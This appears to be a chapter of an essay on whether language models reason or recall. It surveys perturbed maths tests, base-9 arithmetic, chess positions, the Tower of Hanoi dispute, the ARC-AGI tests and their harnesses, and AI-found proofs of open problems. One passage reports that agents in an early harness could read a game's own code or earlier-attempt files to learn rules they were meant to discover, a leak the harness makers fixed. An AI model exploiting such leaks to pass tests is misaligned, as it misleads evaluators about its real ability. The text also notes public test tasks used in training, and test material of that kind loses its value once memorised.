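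In another experiment, Mirzadeh and colleagues added irrelevant facts to questions. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but several models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy fell by up to 65% on questions with irrelevant facts. Showing the models eight worked examples of the same question without the extra fact did not help most of them much.

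This drop is much larger than the one from changing names and numbers, but it is weaker evidence about recall. School word problems rarely include unnecessary numbers, so using every number usually works. A model that does this here is applying a stored procedure that is slightly wrong for the new question, as people do when they bring the conventions of one test to another.

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested only models from 2024 or earlier. We can no longer learn much about leading models from GSM8K, because they were already scoring above 95% by mid-2024.

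### Changed rules

A larger change is to keep the type of task but alter one of its rules. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) did this with 11 tasks in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, including addition in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8 and a solver carries at nine instead of ten. To add 27 and 35, she adds 7 and 5 to get twelve, which is one nine and three left over. She writes 3, carries 1, and gets 63 instead of the usual 62.

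A model may fail only because it ignored the instruction to use base 9. To check for this, the researchers also asked models which number follows a given one. Only a model using base 9 will say that 20 follows 18. GPT-4 usually passed such checks but still did much worse under the changed rules than under the normal ones. In arithmetic, some models' scores fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero.

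The results for different bases suggest that familiarity was the main reason. Models did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers often use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10 but rarely used. Still, some of the models' skill evidently carried over to the changed rules. They usually did better than chance, and models that did well on the normal tasks tended to do well on the changed ones too.

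Wu, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that base 9 may also be inherently harder. Most adults would be slow and careless at it too, though they could get it right with enough time. These models date from 2023, before developers trained models to produce long chains of thought, so they had less opportunity than later models to work carefully.

### Chess positions at three distances from the record

Researchers can use chess to vary how familiar a problem is to a model without changing the rules. For *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (which first appeared in January 2026 as "Trapped in the past?"), Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) asked models for the best move in 1,500 positions. They could not see the models' training data, so they estimated its contents from a public database of more than 2.7 million games between strong players.

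A third of the positions were familiar openings that had occurred at least 1,000 times in the database. For an intermediate group, a program played ten random legal moves for each side and kept only positions that were not in the database. For the unfamiliar group, the program placed both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

A chess engine then measured how much each suggested move worsened the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn. Good moves worsened it by less than 10, and illegal moves counted as 1,000. Some of the GPT-5 figures in this table are calculated from percentage reductions that Pleiss and colleagues report.

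| Average loss per move | Familiar | Intermediate | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 51 | 493 | 846 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 12 | 72 | 299 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 14 | 207 | 729 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended reasoning off | 35 | 434 | 830 |

Every model did worse as positions became less familiar, and progress between generations was also smaller in less familiar positions. From GPT-4o to GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, average loss fell by 70% in familiar positions, 11% in intermediate ones and 6% in unfamiliar ones. Someone who tested only openings would have greatly overestimated how much general chess ability had improved.

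However, unfamiliar positions may be harder. Leela Chess Zero, a specialized program that learned by playing against itself, had an average loss that ranged from 4 to 54 across the groups of positions. Human games cannot have given it an advantage in familiar openings, so part of this difference must come from the positions themselves.

Pleiss and colleagues therefore put more weight on illegal moves, because the rules are the same in every position. Gemini's rate of illegal moves rose from 0.2% in familiar positions to 51.6% in unfamiliar ones, and Claude's from 2.2% to 72.0%. A model with a reliable general procedure for checking moves should not fail this often. But the rules can be harder to apply in some positions. Random placement probably leaves the player in check much more often than an opening does, and a player in check has few legal moves. In one example, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning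 overlooked a check and tried to capture with a knight. The study did not test human players for comparison, which would show how much this matters.

Some of Claude's failures came instead from the researchers' limit of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer. Claude reached this limit in 40% of the unfamiliar positions because it started writing out its reasoning, although the researchers had asked only for a move and a short explanation. Excluding those answers, its rate of illegal moves in unfamiliar positions was 54.3%, still much higher than in familiar positions. However, the limit had cut Claude off mostly in the positions where it needed to reason.

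The effect of reasoning is the most disputable part of the study. Pleiss and colleagues suggest that chains of thought mainly amplify memorization, because moderate reasoning cut GPT-5's loss by 77% in familiar positions but by only 65% in unfamiliar ones. But it reduced the loss by about 40 points per move in familiar positions and almost 550 in unfamiliar ones. The largest percentage reduction, 85%, came in the intermediate positions, none of which were in the database. This suggests that GPT-5 could work out many moves it had not stored when it was allowed to reason. GPT-5 was the only model tested with extended reasoning, and all the models in the study now have successors.

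### When the test causes the failure

Output limits were also central to the dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*. Shojaee and colleagues, most of them at Apple, wanted problems they could make harder without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves and 8 need 255.

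The reasoning models of early 2025 solved small Tower of Hanoi puzzles well, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero at around 8 disks. As the puzzles approached this size, the models also wrote shorter chains of thought, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the algorithm did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lacked general reasoning ability beyond a certain level of complexity.

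Critics replied that the largest puzzles tested how much a model could write. A solution for 15 disks has 32,767 moves. Even at five tokens per move, it would need more than 160,000 tokens, but the limit was 64,000. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes a small test in which models wrote a program to solve the 15-disk puzzle instead of listing the moves. They usually succeeded in under 5,000 tokens. Their success shows that the long list was an obstacle, but it is poor evidence of reasoning, because the program is a standard textbook exercise that the models had almost certainly stored.

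Some of the puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, several actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) also criticizes this flaw. A model that correctly concluded the puzzle had no solution would still have scored zero.

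In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, but replied that the failures had begun much earlier. With 8 disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40, far from any output limit.

Their reply deals with the output limit, but the scoring could still make a gradual decline look like a collapse, because one wrong move makes the whole solution count as wrong. A model that is equally reliable at every move, getting each one right 99% of the time, would solve 73% of 5-disk puzzles, 28% of 7-disk puzzles and only 8% of 8-disk puzzles. Giving it the algorithm would also help little if it already knew the algorithm but made mistakes carrying it out.

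Slips of this kind cannot explain the failures on River Crossing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all 5-disk Hanoi puzzles, which take 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the model had seen few examples. Alternatively, River Crossing may require more reasoning at each step, since the solver has to check who would be left with whom, while a simple rule determines every move in Hanoi. A tester could compare these explanations by disguising Hanoi as an unfamiliar puzzle with the same moves. If Claude's success depended on having seen Hanoi before, its score should fall.

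## Tests made of unfamiliar tasks

A whole test can be built from puzzles that each follow their own rule, so that solving one helps as little as possible with the next. This is more ambitious than disguising the Tower of Hanoi, which only hides a puzzle the model may already know. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019), then a software engineer at Google, argued for such tests and published the first in a series of them.

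### Skill that developers can buy

Chollet starts by observing that developers can reach almost any level of skill at a fixed task by using enough training data or by building the necessary knowledge into the system beforehand. One of his examples is OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at a restricted version of the video game Dota 2 in 2019, after about 45,000 years of simulated play. Its skill was mostly limited to the kinds of play it had practised against, and when OpenAI let the public play it, people who were not champions found ways within days to beat it reliably.

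Chollet therefore proposed to measure skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how much new skill a system gets out of what it started with and what it experiences. In simplified form,

intelligence = average over many tasks of [skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)].

The full version also gives some tasks more weight than others and averages over the different ways a system might learn each one.

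The terms on the right come from the theory of program length and are measured against the shortest computer program that performs a task at the required level. Priors are the share of that program that the system contains before it starts to learn the task. Experience is the relevant information the system receives while learning, as a share of the same program. Chollet counts only what the system does not yet know at each step, so a repeated lesson adds nothing if the system learned it the first time. If the system fails to learn it, the lesson counts again at every repetition, and total experience can exceed 1. Generalization difficulty is the share of the program that neither the priors nor the simplest solution to the training examples would supply. It is zero when the test only requires more of what worked in training.

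Suppose that three hypothetical systems all reach a skill of 0.9 at a new game.

| System | Generalization difficulty | Priors | Experience | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.45 |
| Slow learner | 0.5 | 0.2 | 3.8 | 0.11 |
| Program with the solution built in | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first two start with the same knowledge and reach the same skill, but the slower one needed almost five times as much experience, so it scores a quarter as high. The third plays just as well but scores zero because its engineers left it nothing to work out for itself.

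Nobody can apply the formula to a real model, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program for a task and outsiders do not know what a developer's training data contained. Whether the formula measures the right thing is also disputed. The 2024 dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion comes down to it. The doubt seems justified, because someone who took twenty years to become a good mathematician may now solve problems that a faster learner cannot, and a person who needs a theorem proved will care only about who can prove it.

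Chollet instead designed his tests to keep priors and experience small and roughly equal for everyone. Each task has its own rule, the test-taker sees only a few examples of it, and the designers keep the scored tasks secret. The tasks are supposed to require only the core knowledge that Spelke thinks infants are born with.

### Grid puzzles

The first test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of coloured grids in before-and-after pairs. In a simple invented example, each "before" grid contains several shapes on a black background, and each "after" grid contains only the largest shape, in the colour of the smallest. The test-taker sees about three such pairs and then a new "before" grid, for which she must choose the size of the "after" grid and the colour of every cell. Guessing therefore almost never works, unlike on Raven's matrices, which offer eight answers to choose from.

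Chollet listed the core knowledge he had assumed: that objects hold together and affect one another by contact, that some things pursue goals, that small quantities can be counted and compared, and elementary geometry such as symmetry and the difference between inside and outside. He admitted that he had not measured how much generalization the tasks demanded or shown that scores predict anything else. He also admitted that the set of only about 1,000 tasks might include some similar enough to allow shortcuts.

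ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has the same format, but its tasks require more steps or several interacting rules. People take about 30 seconds on a task from the first test and about 300 on one from the second, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet and Mike Knoop founded to run contests on the tests. The foundation tested ARC-AGI-2 on more than 400 people without training and reports that humans can collectively solve all of it, though the average participant solved roughly 60% of the tasks they tried. When Solim LeGris and colleagues gave ARC-AGI-1 to 1,729 people in 2024, the average score on its harder public tasks was 64%.

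The program that won the first ARC contest, in 2020, searched through combinations of hand-written grid operations and solved about 20% of the hidden tasks. In Chollet's terms, its skill came from priors that its author had built in. Language models did worse. Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024), said they went from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. Their stored knowledge grew enormously over those years, so the test was evidently hard to pass with knowledge alone.

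In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. It was one of the first reasoning models, and it probably did not have vastly more knowledge of the world than GPT-4o. This is some of the best evidence that reasoning can improve separately from knowledge, though it is weakened by OpenAI having trained o3 on the test's public tasks, which may have taught it part of the method.

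AI systems solved most of ARC-AGI-2 in about the time it took to build the next test. The winner of the 2025 contest scored 24%. By that December, a startup called Poetiq had reached 75% on the public tasks by adding its own instructions and code to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). The contest had stricter conditions. ARC Prize had promised in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) to keep its Grand Prize open until someone produced an efficient, open-source system that scored 85%. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that four teams passed that mark in the results of 4 December 2026. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) adds that the system ran offline on hidden tasks, so it could not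 have looked anything up.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the pairs of grids with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and then plan a way to reach it. Each game starts with an easy introductory level, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

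The designers excluded letters, numerals, pictures of familiar things such as flowers or keys, and conventions such as green for "go". They wanted every game to be new, so they treated two games as probably too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. They also checked that random moves solved a level less than once in 10,000 tries, with some allowance for the first level.

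Like Cattell's tests, the games still rely on conventions. One of the public games gives the player three lives. People who have played video games also expect that the game can be won, that the first level will teach them something, and that an odd-looking object probably does something. A villager in Luria's Uzbekistan would have known none of these conventions, but most of the human testers, who were members of the public in San Francisco, must have known them, and any model trained on the web has learned them too.

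Ten people tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. These players also set the standard for efficiency. On each level, the designers ranked the people who had finished it by the number of actions they took and used the middle one as the baseline. The model's score is then

level score = (baseline actions / model's actions)².

If the baseline is 20 actions, a model that takes 20 scores 100% and one that takes 40 scores 25%. Squaring the ratio heavily penalizes trial and error, but only actions in the game count, and a model may think for as long as it likes before each one. A model that beats the baseline on one level gets a little extra credit, which can offset a slower level, but its score for the whole game cannot exceed 100%.

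Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which sum to 15. A model that finishes the first three levels as efficiently as the baseline and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. If it needs twice the baseline on level three, it scores (1 + 2 + 3 × 0.25)/15, or 25%.

An ordinary person would score well below 100%, because the baseline leaves out everyone who failed the level. A player who finishes every level but uses 50% more actions than the baseline scores only 44%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

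The best model at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored about 0.5%. A model would get that score by playing the first level perfectly in four of the 55 secret games used for official scores and scoring nothing elsewhere.

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
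| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| By December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |
| By December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The last two columns differ only in the harness, the software that connects the model to the game.

### What the model remembers between moves

GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% puzzled OpenAI because the same model had just proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics. Earlier low scores had looked like plain failures to reason. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes the foundation's study of 160 games played by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both scored below 1%. The foundation sorted their mistakes into three patterns.

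OpenAI's staff read some of GPT-5.6 Sol's games in the same way and also found that the model seemed slow and confused. But they traced much of the confusion to the harness, which deleted the model's private chain of thought after every move. The model still had its past moves and the short notes in its replies, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn. Once the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

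OpenAI changed two settings. One kept the chain of thought from move to move, and the other, called compaction, summarized the record when it became too long instead of cutting off its beginning. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. Its parameters were the same in both runs, so it had missed about two thirds of the higher score only because it could not remember what it had already worked out.

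The 38.3% and Claude Opus 5's 30.2% come from different games, though The Decoder presented the first score as beating the second. Claude's score was about four times the previous record of 7.8%, which was set on the harder secret games. With the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol did much better on the public games than on the secret ones.

Chollet replied that such settings are "fair game" if their makers did not develop them for ARC-AGI-3 and anyone can use them. He was willing to accept testing different companies under different conditions as long as they reported the settings and the cost. The foundation now gives two scores, one from its standard harness, which carries forward only the notes a model saves, and one from the "provider adapter", which preserves the model's reasoning through the developer's own system. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* breaks the results down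 by reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More effort makes no difference with the adapter, but it raises the score by 24 points with the standard harness, probably because a model that has lost its earlier reasoning can rebuild some of it by thinking longer. The run at maximum effort also cost less than the one at medium effort, about $26,000 compared with about $48,000, because the model needed fewer moves to finish.

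Which score is better depends on the question. The standard harness tests every company's model under the same conditions, and writing useful notes is a real skill. But the human testers who set the baseline did not have to forget their thoughts after each move, so the adapter gives a fairer comparison with people when judging whether a model can learn unfamiliar rules. The choice also affects comparisons between models, since GPT-6.2 Astra leads Gemini 4 Argon by 20 points on the standard harness and by 2.5 with adapters.

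Memory does not account for the whole rise in scores since the summer. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public games with its reasoning preserved. Five weeks later, under similar conditions, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the harder secret games, so it must have been much better at something besides memory.

### Harnesses that supply a method

Other harnesses give a model a method for working out the rules as well as a memory. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which the model first decides which patches of colour are objects. It then writes the rules of the game as a computer program, checks whether the program would have predicted everything seen so far, corrects it when it is wrong, and uses it to plan moves. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on the public games, and a combination of two Claude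 models scored 99%. The team used a stronger model or setting to replay every game that had scored below 80 and kept the better result, which raised both figures.

*NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports that an NVIDIA system using a similar method raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the same games from 13.3% to 85.1%, and that the older GPT-5.5 reached 50.2% with it. Another NVIDIA system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%, and NVIDIA (2026) concludes that system design, and not only the model, can produce frontier performance.

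These gains, unlike OpenAI's, are partly the work of the harness designers. Preserving a chain of thought lets the model keep what it has worked out for itself, but a harness that tells the model to write down the rules, test them and plan with them supplies a procedure that the designers worked out, much like teaching a child how to approach matrix puzzles before testing her. The models still had to find the rules of each game, which no harness contained, so they could evidently do more than their official scores indicated.

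A method can also fit some games better than others. Before the launch, the foundation asked researchers to build harnesses using only three of the public games, then tested them on the rest. On a version of one game, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without the harness. The foundation took this as a reason to leave such harnesses out of its official scores.

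An agent that can run programs may also find the game's own code or files from an earlier attempt, and could then read the rules it was supposed to discover. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) describes leaks of this kind in early versions of one harness and the changes that fixed them.

The launch paper predicted that the best general ideas would move from harnesses into the models, as chain of thought had done. This seems to have happened within six months. Without being told to, GPT-6 Astra turned the games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for keeping track of them. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Open-source systems are further behind. Tufa Labs won the contest for them with 72.56%, and the Grand Prize for ARC-AGI-3 is still unclaimed.

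### New rules, or a learned way of finding them

A model that solves these puzzles may be good at learning new rules of any kind, or it may have learned a procedure for such puzzles from thousands of similar ones, much as twentieth-century test-takers seem to have learned a way to solve matrix puzzles.

The foundation believes that the second has happened, at least in part, with its first two tests. A developer can have a model invent and solve puzzles in the same style, check the solutions automatically, and train the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, a secret puzzle is likely to resemble one the model has practised. As evidence, *ARC-AGI-3* quotes a chain of thought in which Google's Gemini 3 referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6. ARC files use the same numbers for those colours, but the prompt had mentioned neither the numbering nor ARC. This shows that the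 model had seen ARC data, but not that its developer had it practise deliberately, since the public tasks and discussions of them are widely available online.

Very small models provide a cleaner test of how far practice alone can go. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained one from scratch only on ARC puzzles, including the worked examples from the tasks he would test it on. After an hour and a half, it solved 44% of the public evaluation tasks, more than many large language models. He notes that every concept in those tasks also appears in the training puzzles. A good part of ARC-AGI-1 therefore requires no knowledge of the wider world, as Chollet intended, but it may not require general reasoning either. The same model solved only 7% of ARC-AGI-2, so what it had learned from simple puzzles did not carry over well to ones that combine several rules.

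DRE-Bench, which Yue Yang and colleagues published in 2025, tests each rule many times. It has 36 types of grid puzzle at four levels, which rise from changes in an object's attributes to movement in space, then sequences of steps, and finally concepts from physics such as gravity. A program generates new versions of each puzzle that keep the underlying rule but vary in complexity. A model that has found the rule should solve nearly all of them, while one using a shortcut that happened to work should fail when the details change. The models of early 2025, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, were fairly consistent at the lower levels but did badly at the highest, and got worse as the puzzles became more complex.

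Two things complicate that result. First, longer versions of a task give a model more chances to make a mistake, as in the Tower of Hanoi, so a lower score on them does not prove that the model had the wrong rule. Second, DRE-Bench grades its levels as steps in reasoning, but the top level also requires the most knowledge, including some physics. A person who had never heard of the reflection of light would struggle to see why a line in a grid should bounce off a wall.

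Practice on similar puzzles explains less of the results on ARC-AGI-3. Most of the mechanics in the secret games do not appear in the public ones, and a game's first frame does not show its rules, so GPT-6 Astra must have learned most of the rules while playing. Models also do well at games outside the series. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomized challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the model's training data ended, though the game shares many rules with its famous predecessor.

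OpenAI may still have trained GPT-6 Astra on large numbers of invented games, and the model's way of exploring games and writing down their rules may come from that training. The two explanations are compatible, because a model can use a stored procedure to find rules that are not stored. People who have played many video games probably do the same. It is not yet clear how unfamiliar a task can be before the procedure stops working. The foundation's next test, planned for early 2027, may give some indication, since Faisal reports that it will require new ideas as well as known ones.

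Chollet's formula would count such training against a system, because it includes everything the system has learned that helps with the task. The ARC-AGI-3 score counts only what happens after the game begins. Two models that finish every game in as few moves as a person both score 100%, even if one had practised on ten million similar games and the other had never seen one.

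## Problems that nobody had solved

A model that solves a problem nobody had solved cannot have recalled the solution from its training data, however much it practised on similar problems. It may still have relied on remembered facts and techniques, as mathematicians do.

For years, models solved few problems that people had not already solved. In 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, why systems that had memorized almost everything people know had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". Patel said that even a moderately intelligent person who had memorized that much would notice that two things cause the same symptom and see a possible cure. That year, the blogger at Marginal Revolution joked that the models probably had made discoveries and "we just haven't asked them". In February 2025, the blog's *Dwarkesh's Question* reprinted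 the question and added that Patel had still heard no good answer.

The essayist Gwern took the question more seriously and suggested that models lack anything like daydreaming. A person's mind keeps comparing ideas between tasks, while a chatbot does nothing until someone types. He proposed a program that would keep picking pairs of ideas, ask a model to look for a connection between them, and save any interesting connections it found.

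### Ten solutions that were already in print

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president for science, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and made progress on eleven others. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who ran the website the problems came from, called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. GPT-5 had found published papers that solved the problems, and "open" on Bloom's site meant only that he did not know of a solution. Weil deleted the post.

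GPT-5 did useful library work by finding papers that the site's own maintainer had missed, but this was not evidence that it could solve open problems. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, undersold that work by writing that the model had scraped the answers off the internet and regurgitated them. A tester who relies on a list of open problems has to search the literature again after the model answers, because the model may have found something the experts overlooked. This is harder when the model was trained on a forgotten paper and reproduces its argument without citing it.

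OpenAI was more careful in May 2026, when one of its models disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Erdős about distances between points. Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem* notes that the company published supporting remarks by several mathematicians, including Bloom. Epoch AI, a research group, has since made a benchmark from Bloom's site, which listed 1,217 problems, 652 of them unsolved. Results on a fixed list include a model's failures, which company announcements usually leave out.

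Many more results followed from May to November, including a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem in fluid dynamics, as Kai Williams (2026) describes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Patel's question therefore has to change, because models can now make discoveries. For some of these discoveries, enough of the method is public to show what the models started with.

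### A three-page proof from theorems of the 1970s

In the summer of 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which was about fifty years old. A graph is a set of points joined by lines called edges. A cycle is a closed loop of edges, and a bridge is an edge whose removal cuts one part of a graph off from the rest. The conjecture is that every graph without a bridge has a collection of cycles that together use each edge exactly twice. On a cube, the outlines of the six faces do this, because every edge borders two faces. Many graphs cannot be drawn on a flat page without edges crossing, and these have no obvious faces.

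OpenAI's *A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture* begins with two known results. François Jaeger had shown that it is enough to consider graphs in which three edges meet at every point. In the mid-1970s, he and P. A. Kilpatrick independently proved that the edges of any bridgeless graph can be labeled with strings of three binary digits, never 000, so that the labels at every point add up to 000. The addition is done digit by digit, with 1 + 1 = 0.

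The new step replaces each label with a pair of strings whose sum is that label. Suppose the edges at one point have these labels:

| Label on the edge | Pair that replaces it |
|---|---|
| 001 | 000 and 001 |
| 010 | 001 and 011 |
| 011 | 000 and 011 |

Each string in the right-hand column appears exactly twice. If the same is true at every point of the graph, the conjecture follows quickly. For any string, the edges whose pairs contain it form closed loops, because every point has either two such edges or none. Each edge has two strings in its pair, so it lies on two loops.

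The points at the two ends of an edge may give it different pairs. Adding the same string to every pair at a point leaves the pattern intact, so the task is to choose a string for each point that makes the two ends of every edge agree. These strings must satisfy a system of linear equations. The system could lack a solution only if a certain count were odd, but the count includes each edge twice, once from each end, so it is always even and a solution exists.

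A good undergraduate could check this argument in an afternoon. The ideas it uses had been available for decades, and specialists knew them well.

The people at OpenAI told the model how to work but contributed no mathematical idea of this kind. OpenAI's *Prompt Used for "A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture"* gives instructions for running up to 64 copies of the model at once. Most copies were to work without knowing which approach currently looked best, and some were to attack every proposed proof. The prompt also restricted web searches to ordinary background and told the model to assume that a proof existed. That assumption was a real but small hint, since it saved the model from looking for counterexamples. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* gives much of the credit to the instruction not to give up, but nobody can tell how much that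 instruction mattered without comparable runs on a plainer prompt.

The search took just under an hour, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*, so the copies worked at most 64 hours in total. Bloom praised the proof but criticized its lack of citations. Missing citations make it harder to distinguish what a model added from what it took from earlier work.

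### One idea short of a result

The second case involves two problems. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero. A well-known method takes about *n*² steps, and most experts believed that no method could reduce the exponent below 2. They also believed that no method could reduce the exponent below 3 for finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network (APSP). In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a blogger published the reasons he had written down two years earlier for believing both. His main reason was that many people had tried to find faster methods and failed, which he admitted was not mathematical evidence.

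*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both beliefs by reducing the exponents to 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP. For a list of a million numbers, the lower 3SUM exponent would save about 1% of the steps, so the result matters for theory rather than speed. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened it.

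Here too, most of the proof's parts were old. Earlier researchers had shown that a fast way of finding triangles in certain lopsided networks would also speed up 3SUM and APSP. In 1982, Don Coppersmith published a method for multiplying long, thin tables of numbers. The new proof modifies a version of his method to compute only the entries of the product that the triangle problem needs, and shows that this takes few enough operations.

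Virginia Vassilevska Williams was annoyed with herself when she saw the proof, because she had been telling students about the same approach since 2019. She and her student Shyan Akmal had tried it with several other multiplication methods, without success, and had not touched their notes since 2023. After seeing the proof, she gave the notes to two public models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, along with Coppersmith's paper and a paper of related conjectures, and told them not to use the internet. Fable refuted the conjectures in 20 minutes and Opus in 27. After one more prompt, each model found the triangle algorithm, from which the main results follow.

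Without the notes, both models failed in all three of their attempts. In one, Fable concluded that the route probably led nowhere.

These models could evidently put the pieces together once someone had told them what to try, but they did not find the approach themselves. The internal model apparently did. The comparison rests on one successful run per model and benefits from hindsight, because when Vassilevska Williams chose which papers to attach, she knew that Coppersmith's method was the right one, which she had not known in 2023. Still, it separates finding the approach from carrying it out, which can't be done from the finished proof alone.

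### Seventeen million lines on the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is a statement about how regularly prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, compiled all 175,187 files and ran a second, independently written checker on the proof, with no errors.

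*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. The argument derives from one by Sergei Stepanov, who worked on an easier, related problem with polynomials in place of whole numbers. His method, which has no equally convenient counterpart for whole numbers, is to build a polynomial that equals zero many times over at each point he wants to count. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, so if it has a tenfold zero at each point, there can be at most ten points.

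Alpöge writes that he had Claude work with him on combining two ideas from a simplified setting, and that he found the corresponding situation for the real problem. Claude then proposed replacing the repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts, a standard way of turning one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over the numbers up to *X*, the chain would have about √*X* links, or a thousand for the first million numbers. Alpöge says Claude made tens of suggestions as surprising as this one.

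He is the main witness and works for the company that makes Claude, but his account gives considerable credit to both sides. This case also differs from the cycle double cover case in how much a person guided the work. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a contrast between Alpöge's months of expert guidance and the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

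Nobody can yet list what is new in the proof. The 22 November version of Rubinstein's guide for human readers is 265 pages long and still leaves thirteen of the necessary statements unproved. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, object that something people cannot understand is not a proof. Their objection is about the purpose of mathematics and does not suggest that Claude looked the answer up.

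A weaker result, the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", is better understood. One of OpenAI's October proofs settled it, and number theorists have worked through the proof. Many had expected that any such proof would need new concepts, but Alexander Dunn, whose techniques it uses, calls it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

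### A broad store or good reasoning

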